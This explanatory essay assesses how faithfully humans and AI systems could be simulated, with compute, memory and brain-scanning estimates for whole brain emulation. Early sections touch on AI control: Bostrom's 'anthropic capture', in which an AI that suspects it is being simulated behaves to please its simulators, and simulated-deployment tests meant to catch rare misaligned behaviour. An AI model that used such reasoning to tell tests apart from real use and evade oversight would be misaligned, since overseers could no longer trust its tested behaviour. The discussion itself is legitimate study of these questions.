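# How feasible are faithful simulations of humans and AI systems?

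## What counts as a faithful simulation of a person or an AI?

A simulation is a running model that produces a target's behaviour, by whatever internal means. Here the target is a person, an animal, an AI system, or the setting in which one of them acts. Much writing on advanced AI takes for granted that a capable enough computer could run such a model of a human, or of another AI, and learn from it what the original would do. Three claims in particular depend on this assumption, and they require quite different things of a simulation.

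An AI could predict a person or a rival AI by simulating them. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI looking for the most precise model of the people around it may well arrive at one detailed enough to be a person itself. He compared this to how astronomers deduced Neptune, by computing where Uranus should be at each moment and finding it elsewhere. He worried that such an AI might create people and delete them by the million as it discarded hypotheses. This worry arises only if the best prediction of a human takes a detailed simulation, which he thought likely but not certain. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models the simulation of rival AIs mathematically. A player that has another's source code, for example, can give up some utility to simulate it and learn what it will do in the actual game. The company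 Simile already sells a modest version of this kind of prediction. It reportedly trained a model on interviews with hundreds of people, and its chief executive told Bloomberg that the model had forecast eight out of ten analyst questions on a simulated earnings call, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many an experienced finance director would have guessed.

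Developers hope to learn how an AI will behave by placing it in a simulated world. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued for building test worlds that capture the essentials of the real problem and using safe trial and error inside them to improve an AI's alignment (roughly, how well its aims fit those its makers intended). OpenAI tried a more limited approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations recorded with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release.

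The remaining claim is that an AI cannot rule out that somebody is simulating it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a method of control, "anthropic capture", that relies on this claim. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that the AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Whether an AI should reason this way is a separate question from whether anyone could build the simulation it has in mind.

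### Imitating the output, copying the steps

The literature on copying brains into computers uses "simulation" more narrowly. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that later work builds on, distinguishes simulation, which mimics outward results, from emulation, which mimics the internal causal dynamics behind them. In a brain, those dynamics run through neurons, the cells that send electrical signals, and synapses, the junctions through which one neuron raises or lowers the activity of another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and each may connect to thousands of others.

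Their stricter definition starts with a system whose state *x(t)* changes under an input *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and which produces an output *g(x(t))*. A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F = f* up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling is needed because a number in a computer's memory can correspond to a voltage across a cell membrane but is not the same thing. The condition on *F* excludes a system that gets the right outputs only because someone has chosen *G* cleverly.

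*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. If it is trained on one person's diary, it will reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The paper's explanation is that a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

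This thought experiment makes the emulation look slightly more accurate than it would be, because people misremember their childhoods and a faithful emulation would give the same false memory with the same confidence. Still, the example shows that the two approaches differ on questions unlike anything in the data.

The diary model is a behavioural imitation, meaning a simulation fitted to what its target says or does without copying the target's internal steps. An emulation is a simulation that also reproduces the target's internal causal steps, at a stated level of detail. From here on, "simulation" covers both, as in the formal definition above, where an emulation is a simulation that meets one further condition. Usage varies elsewhere. Max Schons co-wrote the 2025 report, in which the diary model counts as a simulation, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* Schons denies that language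 models are brain simulators, because their architecture resembles a brain's about as much as a jet airliner resembles a bird. The diary model simulates a writer, not a brain, so both statements are defensible, but only if the target is specified each time.

A simulation can be faithful "at a stated level of detail" only if it can leave out the finer detail without going wrong. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor, but not the electronics. This works because the computer's logic does not depend on the fine detail of its currents, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Lasers also have scale separation, since one can predict how their light builds up without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large eddies requires modelling the small ones too. Nobody has established whether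 the brain has scale separation, or at what level. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if it has none. That would not rule out imitating a person's behaviour, which does not require reproducing the steps in the brain that produce it.

For an AI system, the choice between emulation and imitation depends on access to the model's weights and the program that runs them. The weights are a very large set of numbers produced by training, and together with the program they determine how a language model responds. Anyone who has both can carry out the same steps as the original and so emulate it at the level of the arithmetic, though there are some difficulties in matching it exactly. An outsider who sees only the model's replies has to train an imitation, like someone who has only a person's diary.

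### Degrees of fidelity

Neither method guarantees a good likeness. Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum properties a model must have to count as a brain emulation, but warn that having them doesn't establish how accurate the model is. A model with every neuron in place but the wrong synaptic strengths would be an emulation in form, yet could behave unlike any real person. By contrast, a crude imitation can be quite accurate within a narrow range. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, published on Cold Takes, gives the example of the American footballer Jerry Rice in the video game *Madden NFL 98*. The programmers made the character run, catch and drop the ball as much like the real Rice as they could in 1997, but the game doesn't simulate his life off the field.

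Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches its target on a stated measure over a stated length of time. For a forecast of how often an AI misbehaves, the measure can be the ratio between the predicted and true rates. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of two if the true rate is 20. There are more choices for a person, because the simulation can be tested in familiar situations or new ones, and over the next few seconds or, since people learn and change, the next few years.

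Chaos is another reason time matters. Even three neurons can form a system in which a tiny initial difference grows until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a brain is therefore probably not simulable on their strict definition. But they reply that brains are also noisy, and that the noise does not stop meaningful mental states from developing. They suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done. A target's noise floor is how much its behavior varies when the same trial is repeated. For example, a friend who is asked the same question on two different days will word her answers differently. If a simulation's answers differ from hers by no more than that, no test of the answers can tell its errors from chance.

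The table sets out four rungs of a ladder of fidelity, with a town's vote on a bus tax as the example.

| Rung | Example | What the simulation has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | The share of voters who will say yes | The total, even if it assigns the votes to the wrong people |
| A typical person | An hour's interview with an invented voter | Answers that hang together as some real voter's might |
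| A particular person's tendencies | How one retired teacher is likely to vote, and the reasons she usually gives | More than one could guess from voters of her age and background |
| That person's exact next words | What she will say to the canvasser at her door tomorrow | The sentence itself |

The levels are ordered by how much the simulation must contain about an individual, and success at one level does not always bring success at the levels below it. For example, a program can simulate many convincing individual voters and still mispredict the result of the vote.

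Sandberg and Bostrom have a comparable scale for brains. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation resembles the original brain in its activity more than any other brain does. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because the closest match may still be wrong much of the time. Higher on the scale is a personalised Turing test, which the copy passes if people who know the original cannot tell which of the two has answered them. This is still not the highest level, because the copy only has to say things the teacher could have said. The noise floor suggests that even a perfect copy of her would often choose different words from the ones she used.

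How faithful a simulation must be depends on its use. To forecast an AI's behaviour after release, a simulation only has to get group averages right. Williams and colleagues, for example, predict how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour will occur, not what the model will tell a given user. But averages can miss rare events. One of their tests looked for new kinds of misaligned behaviour that occur in at least about 0.003 per cent of traffic, and a rarer kind could escape notice and still do great harm. Sandbox worlds of the sort Cannell proposed need somewhat more fidelity, because the simulated people must convince the AI that lives among them. The AI under test is the real system, so its own fidelity is not in question.

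When an AI wonders whether its surroundings are simulated, the standard is also whether the people it meets behave like typical people. They don't have to match anyone who ever lived, as long as the AI can't find anything wrong with them. The simulators would need to reproduce a real individual's tendencies only if the AI knew that person well, perhaps from years of correspondence.

Prediction by simulation is the most demanding of the three, at least in its strong form. Yudkowsky had in mind the most precise model available, which aims at the highest level of faithfulness. Kovařík and colleagues need less detail, since a rival may have only two options, to cooperate or to defect. But their results assume that the simulator learns which option the rival takes on a particular occasion, not just that it tends to cooperate 93 times in 100. Knowing such tendencies would still be very useful to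 a salesman or a negotiator, and researchers try to capture them with digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would.

### Four requirements

A simulation on any rung needs the target's current state, the rules by which that state changes, enough computation to apply them, and surroundings for the target to act in. Sandberg and Bostrom list similar requirements: a database of the low-level facts about a brain, its "local update rules", a computer able to run them, a simulated body and possibly an environment. They stress that this doesn't require understanding how the whole brain works. For example, if a rhythm across the cortex matters to thought and arises from the properties of single neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it is for.

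A person's state includes which neurons connect to which, how strong each synapse is, and the chemistry that modifies both. Memories are stored somewhere in this state. For a language model, the state is the weights and the text of the conversation so far. A behavioural imitation is based on a substitute for the state, such as a diary or an interview, so it lacks information that the person didn't write down or say.

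A brain's rules cover how a neuron responds to its inputs and how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience. A simulation that omits the synaptic changes produces a person who cannot learn, which may be adequate for a five-minute conversation but not for a year. An AI's rules are its program. An imitation's rules come from its own training and may have nothing in common with the target's.

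Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is the addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fractional part. The speed needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on the simulation's level of detail. The simulation is also limited by how many numbers the machine can hold in memory and how fast it can move them.

A simulated person needs surroundings as well as a brain, because a brain without a body receives no signals and has nothing to move. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposes that a simple virtual body and room would provide much of what is needed, as long as the occupant could talk, read and type. He expects observing the brain to be the hard part, and guesses that the hardware of his day might already suffice for the computation. Schons agrees that the main obstacle is getting the data. Computers in the 1980s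 were powerful enough to run simple models of a worm's few hundred neurons, but the data to set those models correctly is still missing. For an AI, the surroundings are the harder part to simulate. Its developer already has its state and rules on file, and Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

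## How much computation does a simulated human brain need?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that running one human brain in real time would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary floating-point operations a second, so the lower figure would require about 15 H100s and the upper figure about 15 quadrillion. The range is this wide because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a model can leave out. Uncertainty about the number of neurons or the speed of chips adds very little to it.

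The computation needed to simulate a human brain depends on the level of detail. Each estimate multiplies the number of things the model tracks by the operations each one needs per time step and the number of time steps per second. The least detailed model treats neurons in groups. It has 10¹³ connections between groups, each needing one operation per step, and runs 100 steps a second, which requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Modelling individual neurons and their spikes, the brief electrical pulses they use to signal, requires 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into thousands of small electrical compartments raises the total to 10²², and tracking about a hundred chemicals in each compartment raises it to 10²⁵. Adding proteins, with their states and locations, raises it to 10³⁰. Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules requires 10⁴³ FLOP/s. El Capitan, a supercomputer that runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸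 FLOP/s, would need more than ten million times the age of the universe to simulate one second at that level.

These numbers are rough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that the factors behind the figure for spiking neurons (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. This tenfold error is small compared with the range of estimates, although it would matter to anyone paying for the machine. Carlsmith also collects other people's estimates, including the neuroscientist Henry Markram's figures of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10²⁹ for a molecular one. Most of the range can therefore come from differences in the level of detail simulated, even without disagreement between experts.

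### Models of a neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs the least computation of any spiking model in common use. It tracks one variable, the voltage across the cell's membrane. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it leaks back towards its resting value. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating one of these neurons takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The model doesn't reproduce some behaviors of real neurons, such as firing in bursts.

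The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952 is based on experiments on the giant axon of the squid. It represents ion channels, the pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through. The channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage, which changes the voltage in turn. Calculating a single spike originally took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. On a computer, the model takes from a few hundred to well over 1,000 operations per simulated millisecond, and it reproduces the shape of the spike as well as its timing.

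Both of these models treat the neuron as a point. Real neurons have branches called dendrites, which receive most of the incoming signals and can combine them before they reach the cell body. A multi-compartment model therefore divides the cell into segments, gives each its own channels and lets current flow between neighbours. Each compartment takes about as much computation as a single-compartment neuron, so the total depends on the number of compartments. Some models have thousands, though two to five may be enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other.

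Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms. A run typically covers picoseconds to nanoseconds of biological time, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, but an ion channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect the method to help indirectly, by supplying physical data for coarser models.

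| Model | What it tracks | Operations per neuron per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 4 to 40 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | A voltage and its ion channels | A few hundred to over 1,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | The same, in five parts of the cell | About 3,500 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, thousands of compartments | The same, along every branch | 1 million to 10 million |
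| Single molecules | Position, speed and state of each molecule | About 10²⁹ |

The last row is the 2008 total of 10⁴³ divided by 10¹¹ neurons. That estimate covers molecules, so a model of every atom would need more computation.

Some evidence suggests that a faithful model needs much of this detail. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of the two neurons they connect fired first, with a precision of under five milliseconds. Hormones and other chemicals can shift a whole network from one pattern of firing to another. Sandberg and Bostrom count about 200 chemical species that take part in changing a synapse. But they add that many may be redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs, in which case a model could replace them with something much simpler.

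Neuron models that need little computation can also do surprisingly well. Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 model uses 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model uses 1,200, and in his own comparison it reproduces 21 biological features to the older model's 19. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the behaviour of Izhikevich's model can change with the length of the time step. Running it accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, which removes much of the advantage.

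Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and got the impression that their starting assumptions played a central role in their views. Some start from a simple model that has had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full biophysics and want evidence before leaving anything out. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap, attendees placed the necessary level of detail between spiking neurons and the hundred-chemical model, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. That range spans a factor of ten million, even though people who attend a workshop on emulating brains are probably more hopeful than most neuroscientists.

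### Matching the brain without copying it

Carlsmith's own conclusion is much more encouraging. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10 per cent. But he is answering a different question, which is how much computation would suffice to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software, regardless of how that software works inside. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying a steel one. Studying the steel bridge could show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not the smallest number needed.

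Carlsmith's main method counts spikes arriving at synapses. If the brain has 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives about one spike a second, and handling a spike takes between 1 and 100 operations, the total is between about 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. Another method scales up from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations a second and scaled that up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

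Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a brain running on about 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but thinks the brain's abilities are unlikely to require more computation than this. If so, nearly all the computation in a 10³⁰ FLOP/s simulation would go to modeling chemistry that doesn't affect what the brain can do.

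The estimates above don't cover the computation needed to copy a particular person. Carlsmith estimates what it would take to match the performance of a generic human brain, and he sets aside whether the system would be continuous with any particular person. One of his sample tasks is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. Language models now do this kind of work without modelling neurons, and doing it doesn't make them copies of particular people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did estimate the computation needed for a simulation at the level of personality. He allowed 1,000 calculations for every spike that reaches a synapse, to cover what happens in the dendrites, and arrived at an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations a second.

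### One brain, worked through

A more explicit calculation gives nearly the same answer. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a moderately complex model in which each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram scheme, in which each has a limited stock of resources. A spike uses up some of the stock, which then recovers, so a recently active synapse may have less effect than a rested one. The computer advances the model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second of brain time.

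Three quantities change at every synapse: the stock that remains, the share of it that the next spike will use, and the current now flowing into the receiving neuron. Moving each of them forward by one step takes roughly a multiplication and an addition, which makes six operations, and the links between them bring the total to about eight. The rest is multiplication:

- One synapse: 8 operations × 10,000 steps = 80,000 FLOP/s.
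- All synapses: 80,000 × 1.7 × 10¹⁴ = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
- All neurons: 3.45 million FLOP/s × 86 billion = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The whole brain: about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron. The long-running debate over how detailed the neuron model should be therefore matters less to the total than one might expect. Giving each neuron 500 compartments instead of five would only about triple the total. Using 100 times as much computation for each synapse would multiply it nearly a hundredfold.

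At 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per chip, reaching 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take about 209,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues give the theoretical capacity of Colossus, the company xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, as over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough for seven such brains. That figure relies on tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers. Language models consist mostly of such blocks, but a brain's connections are sparse and scattered, so a simulation has to use the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which would give Colossus enough capacity for about half a brain.

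### Why memory becomes the limit

The simulation would need nine million H100s to read its synapses from memory fast enough, compared with 209,000 for the arithmetic, and most of the chips' arithmetic units would sit idle. The state of one synapse takes about 16 bytes, so the synapses together fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 34,000 of them could store the model. But the program must read all 2.7 petabytes at every step, 10,000 times a second, and an H100 can read only about 3 terabytes a second from its memory.

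Almost all of this reading is unnecessary. If a synapse receives one spike a second, there is no new spike to process in 9,999 of its 10,000 updates. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. The synapse's three quantities follow known curves between spikes, so the program can calculate their current values in one step. This takes about 100 operations per spike, or 100 per second instead of 80,000. The synapses then need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the total falls to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

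On the figures above, event-driven programs could cut the computation this model needs by a factor of at most about 47, less than the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues expect. The neurons still need updating at every step, which takes 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the overhead of keeping track of events would reduce the saving further. Memory, rather than arithmetic, would then set the number of GPUs required. Even if fewer than 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic, storing the model would still take 34,000, because a synapse takes up memory even when it is inactive.

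Estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s to simulate one brain in real time depend on how few bytes are needed to store each synapse. Even 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Adding the variables for lasting changes at synapses would roughly double the storage, and storing numbers at lower precision would bring it back down to about 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips would hold only 0.8 petabytes, less than five bytes per synapse. Each chip would simulate 8.6 million neurons, and it would take three of those bytes just to identify which of them a synapse connects to.

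The lower figures thus assume that the simulation leaves out the weakest half to three-quarters of the synapses. This may do little harm, since many synapses have very little effect at any given moment, but nobody has tested it on a detailed model of a brain. Some synapses that look useless are only dormant, such as the "silent" synapses Sandberg and Bostrom mention, which stimulation can switch on. The loss might not matter for a generic brain, but for a copy of a particular person, the weak connections could be part of what makes her different from other people.

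Newer chips ease the problem somewhat. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 10,400 of them could hold 3 petabytes with no deletions. But chips' speed has grown much faster than their memory. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, which is 540 times as much, but its processing power is 42,400 times as great. The speed at which chips can exchange data has also lagged, growing by a factor of 1.4 every two years while peak arithmetic speed has tripled.

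### The largest runs so far

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, though their neurons are very simple. In a 2024 run that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons to put in each three-millimetre cube and how strongly the cubes connect, but the scans don't show which neuron connects to which. At the firing rates they tried, the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so one simulated minute took up to about two hours.

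Lu and colleagues adjusted the model until its simulated brain scan resembled a real one, recorded while people evaluated pictures. The correlation between the two reached 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of people's emotional ratings of the pictures correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655. These are decent results for a model of a whole brain, but we can learn little from them about its neurons, because such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of cells, and many different arrangements of those cells would give the same average.

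*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two later supercomputer simulations. The first, in 2025, was more detailed and simulated a mouse cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It used 145,728 nodes, or separate computers, of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. In the second, Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, with 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as Lu and colleagues had.

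The run used 18,432 nodes with a combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or roughly 1 per cent of that. Feng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to memory and communication. A spike carries very little information, so the average message between processes was 357 bytes, while network links work efficiently with messages of several thousand. Sent singly, such messages would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity. The team's program bundles messages going the same way. Because a signal takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, the program can also send spikes ahead of schedule, while the processors are busy with other work. These changes made the whole simulation between 59 and 262 per cent faster than it was with standard methods. Feng and colleagues report how the program scales with machine size, but not its speed relative to a living brain.

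The program saves memory by not storing its synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, the program regenerates that neuron's connections from a stored random seed, which produces the same connections each time. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. The method works only because the connections were random to begin with and never change. A real person's connections are shaped by decades of experience, so a short seed could not regenerate them, and an emulation of that person would have to store every synapse it models. The largest run to date therefore avoids the memory requirement that would be the greatest burden in emulating a particular person.

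### Speed and price

The time step makes it hard to run an emulated person thousands of times faster than the original, a speed that arguments about AI often assume is possible. To run in real time, the computer must finish each step in 100 microseconds. If the brain is split across 20,000 H100s, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons. Updating each neuron takes about 345 operations, so updating all the neurons on a chip takes 11 microseconds per step if the chip runs at its full rate for 16-bit numbers. At five times real time, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for the synapses and for exchanging spikes between chips. At ten times real time, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

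More chips would speed up the arithmetic, but they wouldn't make messages travel faster. A single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, which is longer than an entire simulation step would last at a hundred times real time. The delays in nerve fibres help, because a spike that isn't due for many steps doesn't have to be delivered immediately. The average delay in the LineShine model was 76 steps, but the shortest was one, and spikes with that delay must arrive by the next step.

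Different hardware might raise the ceiling of about five times real time, which is not a physical limit. For present hardware the forecast is optimistic, because it assumes that chips work at full speed, and the LineShine run reached 1 per cent of that. At five times real time, an AI would need 12 minutes to work out what someone will say in an hour's time, provided that it started with a perfect copy of her and knew everything she would see and hear during that hour.

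At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour, or nearly $1 million for a day simulated in real time. Keeping every synapse would require at least 34,000 chips and cost at least $68,000 an hour. If a skilled professional costs $200 an hour, the cheaper emulation costs 200 times as much, or 40 times as much if it really runs five times faster.

A dedicated machine would also need an expensive network. Michael Andregg, who founded an optical computing company, said in a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication. He estimated that networking equipment costs $10 per gigabit per second. At that price, connecting 18,432 nodes as LineShine does would cost about $295 million. Andregg has a commercial interest in the point, but the experience on LineShine supports him. He also thinks emulation may be less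 demanding than people assume if a model of the brain's circuits is enough, and he expects the requirements to fall over the next five to ten years.

These prices cover only running the model. Fitting it to measurements could also take a great deal of computation, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable basis for estimating how much. A simulated body adds almost no computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it needs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is about two H100s.

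### What the models omit, and whether a cheaper copy could replace them

The model behind the figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s leaves out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells, some of which may take part in processing information) and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond). Its synapses also undergo no lasting change. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would resemble a severely confused patient with amnesia. The two human-scale runs are even simpler than this model.

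Adding the missing parts would not necessarily multiply the amount of arithmetic, because many of them change slowly. Gene expression, for example, takes minutes or hours, so a program could update it far less often than 10,000 times a second. But every variable added to a synapse takes up memory even when it rarely changes, and one extra byte for each of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of more than 2,000 H100s. The omissions therefore cast more doubt on the storage estimate than on the speed estimate, unless the missing chemistry also needs fast updates.

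Distillation might reduce the computation needed. AI developers use it to replace large models with smaller networks trained to reproduce their outputs. A distilled emulation would be a network that had learned from an emulated person and could stand in for her using much less computation. Comparing 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ suggests that the reduction could be about 300-fold, although his figure is for matching a brain's abilities, not for resembling a particular person. Izhikevich's neuron model shows that large reductions are sometimes possible for single neurons. However, trained networks don't always need less computation. Carlsmith notes that some estimates based on deep networks that imitate retinal cells imply a higher total for the whole brain than his own, though he gives them little weight.

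How faithful the smaller network could be depends on what it is trained on. If it were trained on the spikes passing in and out of each region of the emulated brain, every simulated second would supply a huge amount of data, and the result would still be an emulation, at a coarser level of detail. If it were trained only on what the emulated person said and did, it would be a behavioural imitation, like the language model trained on a diary. It would have a great advantage over that model because its makers could ask the emulation any question, but its answers on subjects they never raised would still be guesses.

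Nobody has a human emulation to distil, so all this is conjecture. Capturing how a person reacts over the next few seconds seems easier than capturing how her opinions and memories change over a year, because an hour of running the emulation provides many examples of the former, while each example of the latter lasts a year. At $40,000 an hour, each year-long example would cost about $350 million, or $70 million if the emulation ran at five times real time for the same hourly price, and would show only one way the year might have gone. Collecting these examples would also mean simulating a person for all of those years, and if she is conscious, she would live through them.

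## Can a particular person's brain be measured well enough to copy?

Running a copy of a particular person would require a computer large enough to run a human brain, measurements of that person's brain, and knowledge of the rules by which neurons respond to one another and change. The rules are probably much the same in everyone, so scientists would have to work them out only once, but they would have to measure each person's brain separately.

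Copying a person's brain requires both a scan of it and the rules for how its parts behave. A perfect scan without the rules would show how the brain is arranged but not how it works. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. Perfect rules without a scan would produce a working brain, but without any particular person's memories. The rules also determine what the scan has to record. If the strength of a synapse turns out to depend on a protein that the scan didn't record, the brain would have to be scanned again, but it would no longer exist.

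### Scanning a dead brain

Researchers have made nearly all existing maps of synapses with electron microscopes. At death, they flood the brain with chemicals that hold its tissue in place. They then remove the brain, stain it with heavy metals such as osmium so that cell membranes show up, and cut it into sections about 30 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The microscope photographs each section, software lines up the photographs and traces every neuron from one to the next, and people correct the tracing. The sections have to be this thin because the narrowest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide. One millimetre of fibre running straight through the stack crosses more than 30,000 sections, and if the tracing loses the fibre in any one of them, its synapses can end up assigned to the wrong neuron.

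The finished map with the most neurons covers a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It has over 166,000 neurons and appeared in September 2026 after about ten years' work, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

Expansion microscopy makes fine details visible by physically enlarging the tissue. A light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing fine fibres. Researchers fix a piece of brain, form a gel throughout it, treat it with chemicals that loosen its proteins, and add water. The gel swells and moves the molecules apart in proportion. Repeating this with further gels can stretch the tissue sixteenfold in every direction, so that details 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers then mark chosen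 proteins with fluorescent antibodies and can image them with an ordinary light microscope. A whole human brain at this scale would fill about five cubic metres, though researchers would cut it up first.

Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both destroy the brain, and neither captures everything. An electron micrograph shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it has or which ion channels are in the membrane nearby. Those molecules help determine how strong the synapse is and how easily the neuron fires. Expansion microscopy can show them, but only the ones that researchers have labeled. One team has made more than 20 proteins visible in the same piece of mouse brain, far fewer than the 200 or so chemicals involved in changing a synapse. The gel that expands the tissue may also stretch unevenly, and nobody has tried the method on anything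 near the size of a human brain.

Neither method records the brain's electrical activity at the time of death. This is probably the least serious omission. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories, so long-term memory seems to depend on structures that persist when that activity stops.

### Microscope-years and proofreaders

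The best electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Allowing for downtime, they record 100 million to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels if each is 10 nanometres wide, so even at the higher rate:

1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 microscope-years.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a somewhat higher figure of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion, and maintenance would cost about as much again every few years. Using voxels 20 nanometres wide, at the coarse end of what specialists consider adequate, would cut the work by a factor of eight.

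Expansion microscopy is slower at present but could become much cheaper. In 2025, a team using a standard light microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace its neurons. At that rate, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to scan a human brain. Another light microscope, which costs at most $250,000, records voxels 56 times as fast, but nobody has yet combined that speed with the required resolution. If someone did, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 of these microscopes, which would cost $4 billion or less.

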